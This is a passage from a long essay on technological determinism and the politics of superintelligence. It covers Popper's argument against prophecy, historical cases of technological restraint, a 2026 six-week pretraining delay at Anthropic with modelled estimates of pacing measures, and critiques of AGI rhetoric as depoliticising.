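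Technology is presented to most people as a force of nature, which they are to meet with what Vaccari calls "hopeful passivity", yet a few founders are credited with a leading part in bringing it about. Silicon Valley's advertising is also in tension with this passivity, since it presents customers as free individuals whom its products empower.

The best evidence that technology has a fixed direction also makes founders less important, so it is harder to reconcile the two views by saying that individuals affect the timing but not the direction. If Gray would have given the world the telephone without Bell, Bell mattered mainly because he got the patent. Likewise, a founder who thinks AGI is inevitable can't take much credit for it. On this view, founders do control who owns the technology and on what terms others may use it, but legislators can change both.

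Vaccari overstates his case when he claims that the Silicon Valley version has abandoned all pretence of benefiting humanity. Kurzweil promises abundance for everyone, and Altman says he wants superintelligence to be cheap and widely available, though one may doubt these promises. Vaccari is more persuasive about markets. Singularity writers tend to assume that commercial competition and technical progress push in the same direction. Simondon's air-cooled engine is the best example in support of an inner logic, but he thought that markets often hold a machine back by adding superfluous features. If the technically better design differs from the commercially better one, the machine's inner logic cannot determine which one people build.

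### Popper's argument against prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper denied that anybody could know the future course of history at all. He gave the name historicism to the belief that social science can discover laws of historical development and use them to foretell the future. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he offered a refutation in five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
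2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism has an aim it can't achieve, and it collapses.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. People cannot know today what they will only discover tomorrow, because knowing it would mean they had already discovered it. Popper applied this to calculating machines too, arguing that no predictor can work out its own future results before it reaches them. The same limit would apply to a superhuman AI trying to predict its own discoveries.

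Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, applies Popper's critique to Kurzweil. He objects to giving Kurzweil's predictions scientific status on the strength of exponential "laws", not to the predictions themselves. Popper had distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which last only while certain conditions do. His example of a trend was population growth, which he said could change within a decade after persisting for thousands of years. Popper's book appeared three years before von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their curve to world population.

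This is a strong objection to announcing a date such as 2045, but the second step proves less than Popper needs. People can sometimes predict how much difference discoveries will make even when they can't predict what will be discovered. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. Manufacturers stayed close to that rate for decades, using methods that nobody in 1975 could have described. Popper could fairly answer that this was a trend, which lasted because companies kept paying for it, but the forecast was still useful.

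He also expressly allowed conditional forecasts. He contrasted the prediction that a typhoon is coming with the prediction that a shelter will need buttresses on a particular side to withstand one. He thought social science should aim for predictions of the second kind, which identify steps people can take. Davidson and Houlden's model of an intelligence explosion is of this kind. It gives the speed of software progress if AI does all the research, returns to research exceed a threshold and nobody pauses. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 is much closer to prophecy, because he treats it as settled that the trend will continue.

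Even so, Popper's argument is a problem for conditional forecasts of AI. Davidson and Houlden's threshold depends on how hard future ideas will be to find, which is a question about knowledge nobody has yet. This helps explain why estimates of the returns range from far below the threshold to far above it. For the same reason, the argument counts against certainty that an intelligence explosion will never happen.

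In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom criticises Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz for arguing that preparing for the future requires knowledge, a capacity to learn and healthy institutions, but not accurate prediction. He replies that each of these relies on prediction in some way. Learning from experience, for example, helps only if the future resembles the past closely enough for the lessons to apply.

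### Competition without a plan

The strongest case for technological determinism rests on competition between societies and doesn't require laws of history. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe calls this mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Societies adopt technologies for many reasons, and some of those technologies make a society much stronger in war or richer in trade. Its rivals then have to copy them or risk defeat and decline. After enough rounds of this, the surviving societies all use the technologies that won, including some that most of their members would rather have done without. Japan's hurried modernisation after 1868, under pressure from Western navies, fits this pattern well.

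Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they consider. A historian who studies one machine in one decade will find engineers, customers and officials making choices. Someone who compares continents over several centuries will see less evidence of choice, because societies whose choices weakened them have either changed course or lost their independence.

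Japanese armies used guns in large numbers in the late sixteenth century, but the Tokugawa shoguns then restricted gunmaking for more than two hundred years. Historians dispute how far Japan gave up the gun. Japan could keep the restrictions because it was at peace and no foreign power was threatening it, and they did not long outlast the arrival of American warships in 1853. *Water Above the Ocean*, a LessWrong essay, gives the Amish as an example of a group that has survived despite all the incentives of the modern world. The Amish can refuse much modern technology partly because they are protected by a national army that uses it, and a whole country that followed their example would not have that protection.

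Competition has this effect only on technologies that give a large advantage, and people can be wrong about which ones do. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) quotes Vladimir Putin saying of AI that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world". Governments that believe him will race to develop AI whether or not he is right. Historians can make a similar mistake. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into determinism without stating it, for instance by crediting a victory to the winner's weapons and neglecting all other causes.

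Competition also depends on rules that people make. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He thinks emerging technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation can change which direction is profitable. For companies, this is compatible with Dafoe's argument, because they compete under a government that can bind them all. States have no government above them, so they need agreements that each can trust the others to keep.

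Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture concerns a much longer period. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the claim that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development does not cease. The conjecture is plausible because later generations can find capabilities that earlier ones missed. But it gives no date, and because it is conditional on continued development, it cannot show that development must continue. Bostrom also recognised that the conjecture would be false if people never developed some important technology even though research in general went on. Lasting restraint on a single important technology would therefore make it false.

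Even if the conjecture is true, people still have many choices. They do not necessarily use every capability they obtain. The order of discovery also matters, since a world that has the vaccine before the engineered virus is much safer than one that gets the virus first. Someone could accept the conjecture and still agree with Hui that technology can serve different purposes.

### Technologies that people have held back

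Human cloning is the clearest case of restraint so far. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of human babies. In 2018 a team in Shanghai cloned monkeys by a similar method. Cloning a person may therefore well be feasible, but nobody has produced credible evidence of doing so. Countries gave up very little by holding back. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 reconstructed eggs, and few doctors would risk failures on that scale with women and babies. No army or large industry stood to gain from cloned people either, and infertile couples had other ways to have children.

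A similar restraint on editing human embryos was tested in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had produced gene-edited babies, although most of his profession opposed doing so. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No rush of imitators followed, because other researchers lost nothing by declining to copy him.

Supersonic passenger flight was abandoned largely for economic reasons. The US Senate stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flight over American land because of the noise. Concorde entered service in 1976, but it burned a great deal of fuel, carried few passengers and could fly at full speed only over the sea. When it retired in 2003, travellers went back to crossing the Atlantic at less than half its speed. Airlines that stayed with slower aircraft did better than those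 that bought Concorde, so competition favoured restraint, though it may not always do so. In June 2025, as American start-ups prepared to try again, President Trump ordered the regulator to lift the ban.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test because their military value is enormous, and early restraint failed. Many of the physicists who joined the American bomb project feared that Germany would build the weapon first. By late 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany would not, but Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience, and the project continued. Restraint worked better later, when countries acted together. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Most governments have signed a treaty not to build it, inspectors can keep track of uranium and plutonium, and several countries that could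 build a bomb rely on American protection instead. These conditions can break down. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under a 1987 treaty, with inspectors at each other's sites, but the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* concludes that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It contrasts biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference with Boeing. The biologists agreed on precautions for the new methods of recombining DNA, which helped keep research from getting ahead of the understanding of its risks. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result.

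AI is more like nuclear weapons than cloning, because states and companies expect to gain a great deal from it. Training the largest models takes scarce chips and big data centres, which inspectors could count much as they count centrifuges. But a finished model is a file that a thief can copy.

### A six-week delay at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before training the next generation, and that no incident had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its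 latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low.

The six-week delay sets Anthropic back by only a few days because it applies to one training run, not to the company's research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale work continues and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods with existing models, and the run that starts in January can use what they find.

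A slightly different measure would have a much larger effect. Amodei also proposed a waiting period between finishing a new frontier model and using it to improve later ones. He suggested 60 to 90 days by law, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment. Lifland's estimates, all medians from wide ranges, are:

| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
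| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; of nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5–5 months |

The waiting periods achieve more because they apply to every model in turn, so each one starts helping with its successor later. But as Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Using the same group's model, they find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. None of these measures would gain anything close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei (2026) hoped for in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

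The figure of two to three days therefore applies mainly to a weak measure. It doesn't show the most that Anthropic could do alone, and we can infer little from it about what several companies could do together. It also counts only the date capabilities arrive. The six weeks may be worth more than a few days if the company uses them to make its models harder to steal.

However, even if the leading company stopped altogether, it could hardly delay the next capability by more than its lead over the runner-up. Amodei puts the gaps between American companies at a few months at most. If all American companies slowed down together, the delay would be limited to their lead over China, which he puts at 6 to 12 months at most, while a worldwide agreement would have no such limit.

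The American limit may be less strict than this, because Chinese companies learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. If American laboratories held back their models for another six months, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy, and the gap might barely change. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that American rules would slow China. But there is little evidence about how much Chinese companies gain by copying, and they would presumably become less dependent on American models if they had no new ones to learn from.

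Whether companies would keep to a joint slowdown depends on what each wants. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports the objection that the industry could stop the work itself. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, however, the work would continue even if one of them stopped.

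The companies may be in an easier position than that. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines a company that thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the company itself moves fast, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Such a company would not want to stop alone. But suppose it also thinks the chance is 90% if everyone slows down together. It would then prefer to slow down, and would race only if it feared the others wouldn't. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Reliable proof that the others have slowed down may be enough to solve a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties. The more a company values winning for profit, the closer its situation is to a prisoner's dilemma.

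At present there is no public proof of Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But rivals would need better evidence before they slowed down in return. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees would provide part of that verification.

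The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have so far refused to agree to a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected one because "whoever wins AI wins", while China dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook". This strongly suggests that an agreement isn't close, but it is weaker evidence that one is impossible. Washington and Moscow were still Cold War enemies when they agreed to destroy missiles in 1987, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has pointed to that kind of treaty as a loose model for a pause.

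Amodei (2026) combines choice and necessity in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that developers and the societies that govern them can largely determine how dangerous AI becomes, but that stopping or pausing would be "both infeasible and undesirable". These are separate objections, and the blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei thinks it would be, the obstacle is competition, which an enforceable agreement could remove. If he doesn't, he favours continuing for reasons other than competition, and the public can dispute them.

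## What it means to call the singularity depoliticising

Political scientists say a question has been depoliticised when a society stops treating it as something it can decide. For example, people can argue about an indefinite pause in AI development only if they believe that somebody could bring one about. Critics of the singularity sometimes use "depoliticising" more loosely, for anything they dislike about the idea. In the narrower sense, the charge fits some writers on the singularity much better than others.

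### Hay's four spheres

The British political scientist Colin Hay defines politics as "the capacity for agency and deliberation in situations of genuine collective or social choice". *Why We Hate politics by Colin Hay*, Leighton's review of Hay's 2007 book, explains how Hay sorts issues into four spheres based on this definition. In the realm of necessity, people think nothing they do makes a difference. In the private sphere, individuals and households choose for themselves. In the public sphere, people argue about an issue openly, but no government has taken responsibility for it. In the governmental sphere, ministers or legislators decide. An issue becomes more political as it moves from necessity towards government, and less political as it moves back.

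One of Hay's examples of politicisation is smacking children, which was long a matter for parents until campaigners made it a public controversy and some governments, including Scotland's, banned it. Asking shoppers to save the environment by buying different products moves an issue the other way, from governments to households.

The word "genuine" in Hay's definition matters. An astronomer who announces an eclipse doesn't depoliticise it, because nobody ever had a choice about it. Similarly, if nothing could prevent superintelligence, people who said so would be reporting a fact. Critics who call the singularity depoliticising therefore have to show that a choice exists, but not that superintelligence is far off. Whether a choice exists depends on how far competition really limits what companies and states can do.

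Depoliticisation is not always bad. In 1997 Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, let the Bank of England set interest rates, partly because politicians are tempted to cut them before elections. Leighton notes that Brown liked to cite this as proof of his democratic credentials, but Hay distinguishes giving power away to take the politics out of a decision from giving it to people who will deliberate about it. Critics who call the singularity depoliticising therefore also need to explain why the public, rather than a body of experts, should decide about AI.

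### Delegation, silence and fate

Matt Wood and Matt Flinders built on Hay's scheme in a 2014 article. Wood's summary in *Rethinking Depoliticisation* gives three ways an issue can leave politics. In governmental depoliticisation, ministers delegate decisions to technocrats or agencies at a distance from elected government. In societal depoliticisation, politicians, journalists and campaigners discuss an issue less, so it drops out of public debate. In discursive depoliticisation, people present an issue as a matter of fate.

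These forms of depoliticisation can occur separately. In Britain an independent authority licenses fertility clinics, but the public still argues about what doctors may do with embryos. An issue can also be depoliticised while everyone is talking about it. Wood gives the example of immigration, which may dominate the news even though the only policy discussed is limiting it as far as possible. People may also talk constantly about climate change without suggesting that anyone can do anything about it.

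The amount of debate about AI therefore does not rebut the charge of depoliticisation. *Whose Singularity?* (Davis, 2021) complained that utopians and dystopians generally both presumed that general AI was inevitable, as if it were evolving independently of human interests. People can disagree bitterly about whether a machine will save or destroy humanity without asking whether anyone should build it.

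### Decisions left to laboratories

Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of the governmental form. Dario Amodei decided to postpone the training run, and he will decide whether to extend the delay. But no minister delegated this decision to him, because governments had never taken it on. In Hay's terms, the issue had not yet reached the governmental sphere. A remedy such as giving the decision to an independent regulator would therefore make it more political, although the same step would make it less political if a parliament had been making the decision.

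The story of a coming superintelligence invites people to leave such decisions with the companies by an inference like this:

1. Superintelligence is coming and may be extremely dangerous.
2. The people building it understand the danger better than anyone else.
3. So they should decide how, and how fast, to build it.

The argument goes wrong in the step from 2 to 3. Engineers may know more than anyone about their own nuclear reactor, but a government inspector decides whether they can switch it on, because the neighbours share the risk. Expertise doesn't give someone the right to decide what risks other people run. Even the Bank of England chooses only the interest rate, while the government sets the inflation target and Parliament can take back the Bank's power to set rates. An AI company that decides how much risk is acceptable is setting the target as well as choosing how to meet it.

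*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of AI companies' essays, argues that the companies make a show of humility as part of their claim to authority, so asking them to be humbler achieves little. It also identifies a real difficulty with public control. Deliberating about trade-offs assumes that people can know them in advance, and at the frontier of AI they can't. That is a good reason for a public body to revisit its decisions often, but not for leaving them to companies, which don't know the trade-offs either.

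### Reforms that seem pointless

In *Accelerating into the singularity*, Carrigan (2018) quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's warning that the economy, the government, the law and the state would not survive a singularity in their present form. Someone who believes this might reason that there is no point in repairing institutions that will soon be gone, so labour law and police reform can wait. O'Sullivan parodies this reasoning in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), asking, "Why reorganize the workplace when work itself might soon be obsolete?"

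Reforms can still be worthwhile even if a singularity is expected to make them obsolete. Suppose a law to limit how hard software can drive warehouse workers takes two years to pass, and robots take over the warehouses in ten. Workers would still benefit for eight years, and their rights over the software would put them in a better position to bargain over the robots. But somebody who expects work to disappear within five years does have reason to put less effort into a pension reform that will take forty years to produce benefits, though how much less depends on how confident they are in the forecast.

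This is the societal form of depoliticisation, but the issues people stop discussing are ones such as warehouse software, not superintelligence itself. The charge therefore assumes that attention to superintelligence reduces attention to these issues, which experiments can test. Alarm about future machines could instead make people more suspicious of the ones already used to manage them.

### Arrival as a certainty

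In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a huge investment in AI data centres. Son said that "AGI is coming very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* opens with the quotation as an example of how executives and investors present AGI as inevitable. Their certainty is odd, because they don't agree on what AGI is. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, notes that definitions range from machines that do economically useful thinking to a new form of superintelligent life.

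Presenting AGI as certain is the discursive form, and it invites people to reason as follows:

1. If superintelligence is possible, somebody will eventually build it.
2. So it will arrive whatever anyone does.
3. So the only questions left are who will build it first and how everyone else will adapt.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. Perhaps somebody will build superintelligence, but only because nobody will do enough to stop them. Ancient philosophers called a version of this mistake the Idle Argument: if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover by calling the doctor. Similarly, a forecast of superintelligence by 2035 includes assumptions about what investors will spend and what governments will allow. People who change their behaviour because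 of the forecast can make it false.

Step 3 would be wrong even if step 2 were right. Demographers are almost certain that most rich countries will have older populations in 2040, yet pensions and retirement ages are still among the most fiercely disputed subjects there. Even if superintelligence were equally certain, people could still dispute who should own it, how to tax it and what its owners may use it for.

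### Apocalypse and management

The geographer Erik Swyngedouw argued in *Apocalypse Forever?* (2010) that a warning of catastrophe can be depoliticising, even though it is meant to make people act. He accepted that climate change was real and serious, but objected to how politicians and campaigners presented it, as a single catastrophe threatening all of humanity, with carbon dioxide as the enemy. If everyone is a victim and the enemy is a gas, there is nobody to argue against. The remaining task is to lower carbon dioxide levels, which is a job for scientists, economists and the managers of carbon markets. People no longer treat the questions of who owns the energy companies, and who should consume less so that others can consume more, as part of the problem.

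Swyngedouw called this condition post-political. People still argue, but only about techniques, within an economic order they no longer question. The Swedish sociologist Ulf Himmelstrand described something similar in 1962 as "a dull, technical discussion about means for promoting goals questioned by none". Toplišek, in *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism*, quotes him as an early student of the subject.

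The parallel with AI is close. In much writing about superintelligence, humanity as a whole is in danger, the enemy is a machine with the wrong goals, and AI alignment specialists have the job of correcting those goals. O'Sullivan makes nearly the same complaint, that treating alignment as the central problem assumes the challenge is technical and not political. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) reports from his own experience that people at AI risk conferences readily discuss laws to stop AGI from controlling society but avoid discussing how AI companies might control it, because that sounds political. This is one sceptic's impression, but it illustrates how the narrowing of a debate might look from inside.

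A technical problem can be real, however. A society that had settled who should own AI and who should profit from it would still need to know whether a powerful system would follow instructions. Swyngedouw's argument is a reason to object when experts' answers to that technical question replace answers about ownership and profit, but not a reason to stop asking it.

Climate politics after 2010 also suggests that post-political conditions are less stable than they look. *Politicisation beyond Post-politics* describes how new movements, including right-wing populists and the school strikers of Fridays for Future, have repoliticised the supposed consensus. The school strikers did so with apocalyptic language. Greta Thunberg told the World Economic Forum in 2019 that "our house is on fire" and blamed people in power. Swyngedouw had already observed in *The Non-political Politics of Climate Change*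 that the elite's agenda changed after the financial crisis of 2008, when political energy turned from the climate to restarting the economy, regardless of the environmental damage.

Meyer (2020), in *The politics of the "post-political"*, argues that the diagnosis of depoliticisation contributes to the problem, because people who keep hearing that politics has ended become worse at noticing opportunities for change. The same could happen with AI, since critics who insist that a few companies have closed off every alternative are also describing a future without choices. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) makes this point about some critical scholars, who see reform as futile. It groups them with accelerationists, who reject regulation, and with people who fear human extinction and want centralised control, because all three treat the course of AI as already determined.

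Toplišek makes a different objection, that Hay's model tracks issues as they move between spheres but doesn't explain what moves them. Toplišek looks for the cause in liberalism and its trust in markets. If commercial competition keeps the important decisions about AI inside companies, those decisions would stay there even if people stopped believing in the singularity.

### AGI as the argument to end all other arguments

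Three publications from 2025 make the case against AGI and superintelligence at length. The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in the technology industry, devoted a chapter of its annual report to AGI, calling it "the argument to end all other arguments". By this it means that AGI is a goal so abstract and absolute that it automatically takes priority over all others. Its best example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. According to AI Now, he dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate by arguing that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change, so AGI has the best chance of solving it.

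The obvious weakness in Schmidt's argument is that if the obstacle is people's unwillingness to cooperate, they won't cooperate on a machine's climate plan either, however good it is. He could reply that AGI might invent energy so cheap that nobody needs persuading, and falling prices have spread solar panels faster than many treaties would have. But that would be a bet on a particular invention, and the public can ask how likely it is to succeed, what it would cost and who pays if it fails.

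AI Now also says that the race for AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". It then describes the American government using investment, executive power and deliberate inaction on regulation to push its companies ahead. These descriptions are compatible only if the problem is that governments pursue a single course of action, rather than doing nothing. The problem would then be the same as in Wood's immigration example, where officials are busy but consider only one policy.

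AI Now's chapter is most persuasive on who loses influence. If AGI is about to transform every profession, the people who understand AGI become the experts on hospitals and schools. Nurses who want a say in how a hospital uses AI, or parents who oppose facial recognition in classrooms, are then seen as people the change will happen to. Because AI Now names specific groups and decisions, other researchers could check whether nurses have lost influence where managers expect AGI.

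AI Now supports these claims mostly with quotations and examples, which show that people use AGI as an argument but not how often it persuades anyone. It also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers from early 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is evidence about the forecast, but it doesn't show whether forecasting AGI stifles debate. It also predates the systems that now write most of the code at leading laboratories.

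### O'Sullivan on manufactured inevitability

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a broader and angrier case. He argues that executives make superintelligence seem inevitable by repeating that it is, and he takes their claim that nobody can stop progress to mean that nobody can stop them. He also argues that attention to superintelligence abandons people whom AI already harms, and that the companies present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians.

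He describes specific harms. Handheld devices direct Amazon's warehouse workers and time their breaks, and hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of abuse so that AI can learn to filter them. None of this requires superintelligence, and legislators could regulate it now. His evidence that fear of superintelligence stops them from doing so is weaker. He cites the emphasis on powerful future models in an American executive order of 2023, which President Trump had revoked almost a year before the essay appeared. He also cites the European Union's AI Act, but admits that it attempts to regulate present harms. Many of its detailed rules concern current uses such as hiring, credit and policing.

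O'Sullivan also distrusts the forecasts because human-level AI has always seemed a couple of decades away, close enough to attract investment but too distant for anyone to be held to account. Many old forecasts fit this pattern, but Kurzweil has kept to the same dates for two decades. He can be embarrassed if those dates prove wrong, so he is easier to hold to account than O'Sullivan's description allows.

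He has better evidence for the claim that a few people make the decisions. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which had a duty to humanity under the company's charter, dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed, most employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. This shows how little even an internal check could do against investors and staff, but not that belief in superintelligence defeated the board.

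O'Sullivan is fairer to his opponents than his tone suggests. He grants that writers such as Bostrom clarified questions of control and long-term risk, and he objects mainly to what happens to their ideas in business and politics. He proposes alternatives such as citizens' assemblies with real authority over uses like facial recognition, and data projects that answer to indigenous communities, like those of the Māori network Te Mana Raraunga. He also wants developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it, and international limits on the most dangerous research. Many people who fear superintelligence want both of these measures too.

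### Mueller on the illusion of AGI

In *Artificial General Intelligence* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". He thinks people who believe in it wrongly suppose that a machine's intelligence can be general without limit, that machines will acquire human-like goals and a will to survive, and that superior powers of calculation would give a machine power over the physical world. He would regulate AI one application at a time, using copyright law for training data, for example, and medical regulators for medical software.

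Mueller supports his case with conceptual argument, not a study of what governments have neglected. His point about physical power is the strongest, because a machine that can design a factory still needs someone to build it. His point about human-like goals is too weak to support his conclusion. I. J. Good's machine only had to be good at designing machines, and a system without human-like goals can still do serious damage by carrying out a task in a way its owners never intended. Mueller's proposal to regulate by application works well when a system has a known use, but the same general model may write software and help design chemicals, and no existing agency is responsible for the model itself.

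Mueller mainly argues that AGI is a false idea and that it distracts governments from real problems. But an idea can be false or distracting without being depoliticising. In the 1960 American presidential election, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, when in fact the United States was ahead. His claim may well have distracted voters from better uses of public money, but it also made nuclear strategy, which officials and generals had largely kept to themselves, an election issue.

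The charge of distraction is about how people divide their attention. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* makes only this charge, arguing that AGI is so poorly defined that it draws researchers and policymakers away from goals they could reach soon. It cites the same early 2025 survey, in which 77% of researchers prioritised designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Someone could accept this argument whether they wanted a parliament or a committee of experts to set the priorities.

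Depoliticisation is also distinct from self-interest. Salvaggio thinks the evidence for AGI is flimsy, but he doesn't dismiss the people who worry about it as "cynics and frauds". He describes well-meaning professionals who leave corporate power out of the discussion to keep lawmakers listening. If he is right, people can depoliticise a subject sincerely, with nothing to gain, so exposing who profits from the singularity wouldn't be enough to make it political again.

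### Warnings that ask people to act

O'Sullivan includes "the last invention humanity would ever need to make" in his history of the idea but omits Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. The omission makes the tradition look more fatalistic than it was. Good's condition gives people a task, as does much of the later writing about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state a condition in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they ask governments to agree that nobody will build superintelligence. Even if they are badly wrong about the danger, they are demanding one of the largest collective decisions ever proposed.

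Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity* defends the idea in general terms by arguing that critics target "timescale determinism", "outcome determinism" and hype, attitudes that some believers hold but others don't need. This defence works for Good in 1965 and for Chalmers, who allowed that people might choose to prevent the singularity. It doesn't work for Kurzweil, who gives a date and usually predicts a good outcome, or for Good in 1998, when he had become a fatalist. The charge of depoliticising therefore applies to particular statements about the singularity, and sometimes to only part of what one person believed.

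Swyngedouw's supporters can reasonably reply that the climate policies he criticised were also calls to act, but were addressed to experts. A demand that laboratories spend more on alignment research leaves everyone else waiting for the results. A demand for a treaty is different because legislators have to vote on the treaty, and voters can remove them from office. However, a treaty could also give inspectors wide powers that few people had discussed.

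Whether a warning depoliticises an issue depends much less on how alarming it is than on whether it identifies something people can change. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. It was a frightening claim about the whole planet, and it was correct. Manufacturers disputed it, consumers gave up spray cans, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. If the chemists had softened the warning to keep people calm, there would have been less political action.

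### Two meanings of "not inevitable"

The statement that superintelligence is not inevitable, which seems a natural response to fatalism, can mean either that people could prevent superintelligence if they chose to or that it probably won't happen. Someone who takes it the second way has no reason to prepare. Similarly, an engineer asking for money to repair a dam might tell a family that a flood is not inevitable, and the family might then decide against insurance.

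Critics encourage this confusion when they combine the two. O'Sullivan says the decision whether to pursue AGI is about values and belongs to citizens. He also calls superintelligence theoretical and compares work on it to medieval theology. Readers who accept that comparison are unlikely to want a citizens' assembly on superintelligence.

The difficulty is clearer in Mueller's position that AGI is an illusion. Hay's realm of necessity includes the impossible as well as the inevitable, since people can't decide about either. If Mueller is right, whether to build AGI is no more a political question than whether to build a perpetual-motion machine. But if he is wrong, his argument will have removed from public choice something that people could have decided, which is what he and other critics accuse the prophets of AGI of doing.

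A forecaster can avoid both kinds of fatalism by saying what the forecast depends on. "Laboratories will probably build superintelligence by 2035 unless governments limit the largest training runs" is no more comforting than Son's announcement at the White House, but people who object can see which decision to fight over, and people who want superintelligence can see what they would have to defend.

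## The singularity as a story about the end of history

Many critics see the singularity as a religious story in scientific language. In this story, the present world is in crisis, a sudden transformation ends it, and the survivors enter a better one. If these critics are right, the Book of Revelation may have shaped the idea as much as I. J. Good did, and people may believe in the singularity for reasons that have little to do with computers. Some historians disagree and think the singularity is a new kind of story, in which the past does not lead to the future.

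### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with last things, such as the end of the world and the final judgement. In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that modern ideas of progress are eschatology in secular form. Greek historians had mostly expected the rise and fall of states to repeat, whereas Christians expected a single sequence of events from creation to the last judgement. According to Löwith, thinkers such as Hegel and Marx kept the sequence but left out God, so Marx's classless society replaced the kingdom of heaven. Hui quotes Löwith's remark that it is "essentially a Hebrew and Christian assumption" that history has an ultimate purpose. Löwith thought history had no such purpose, and that modern thinkers had kept a hope after giving up the faith that had justified it.

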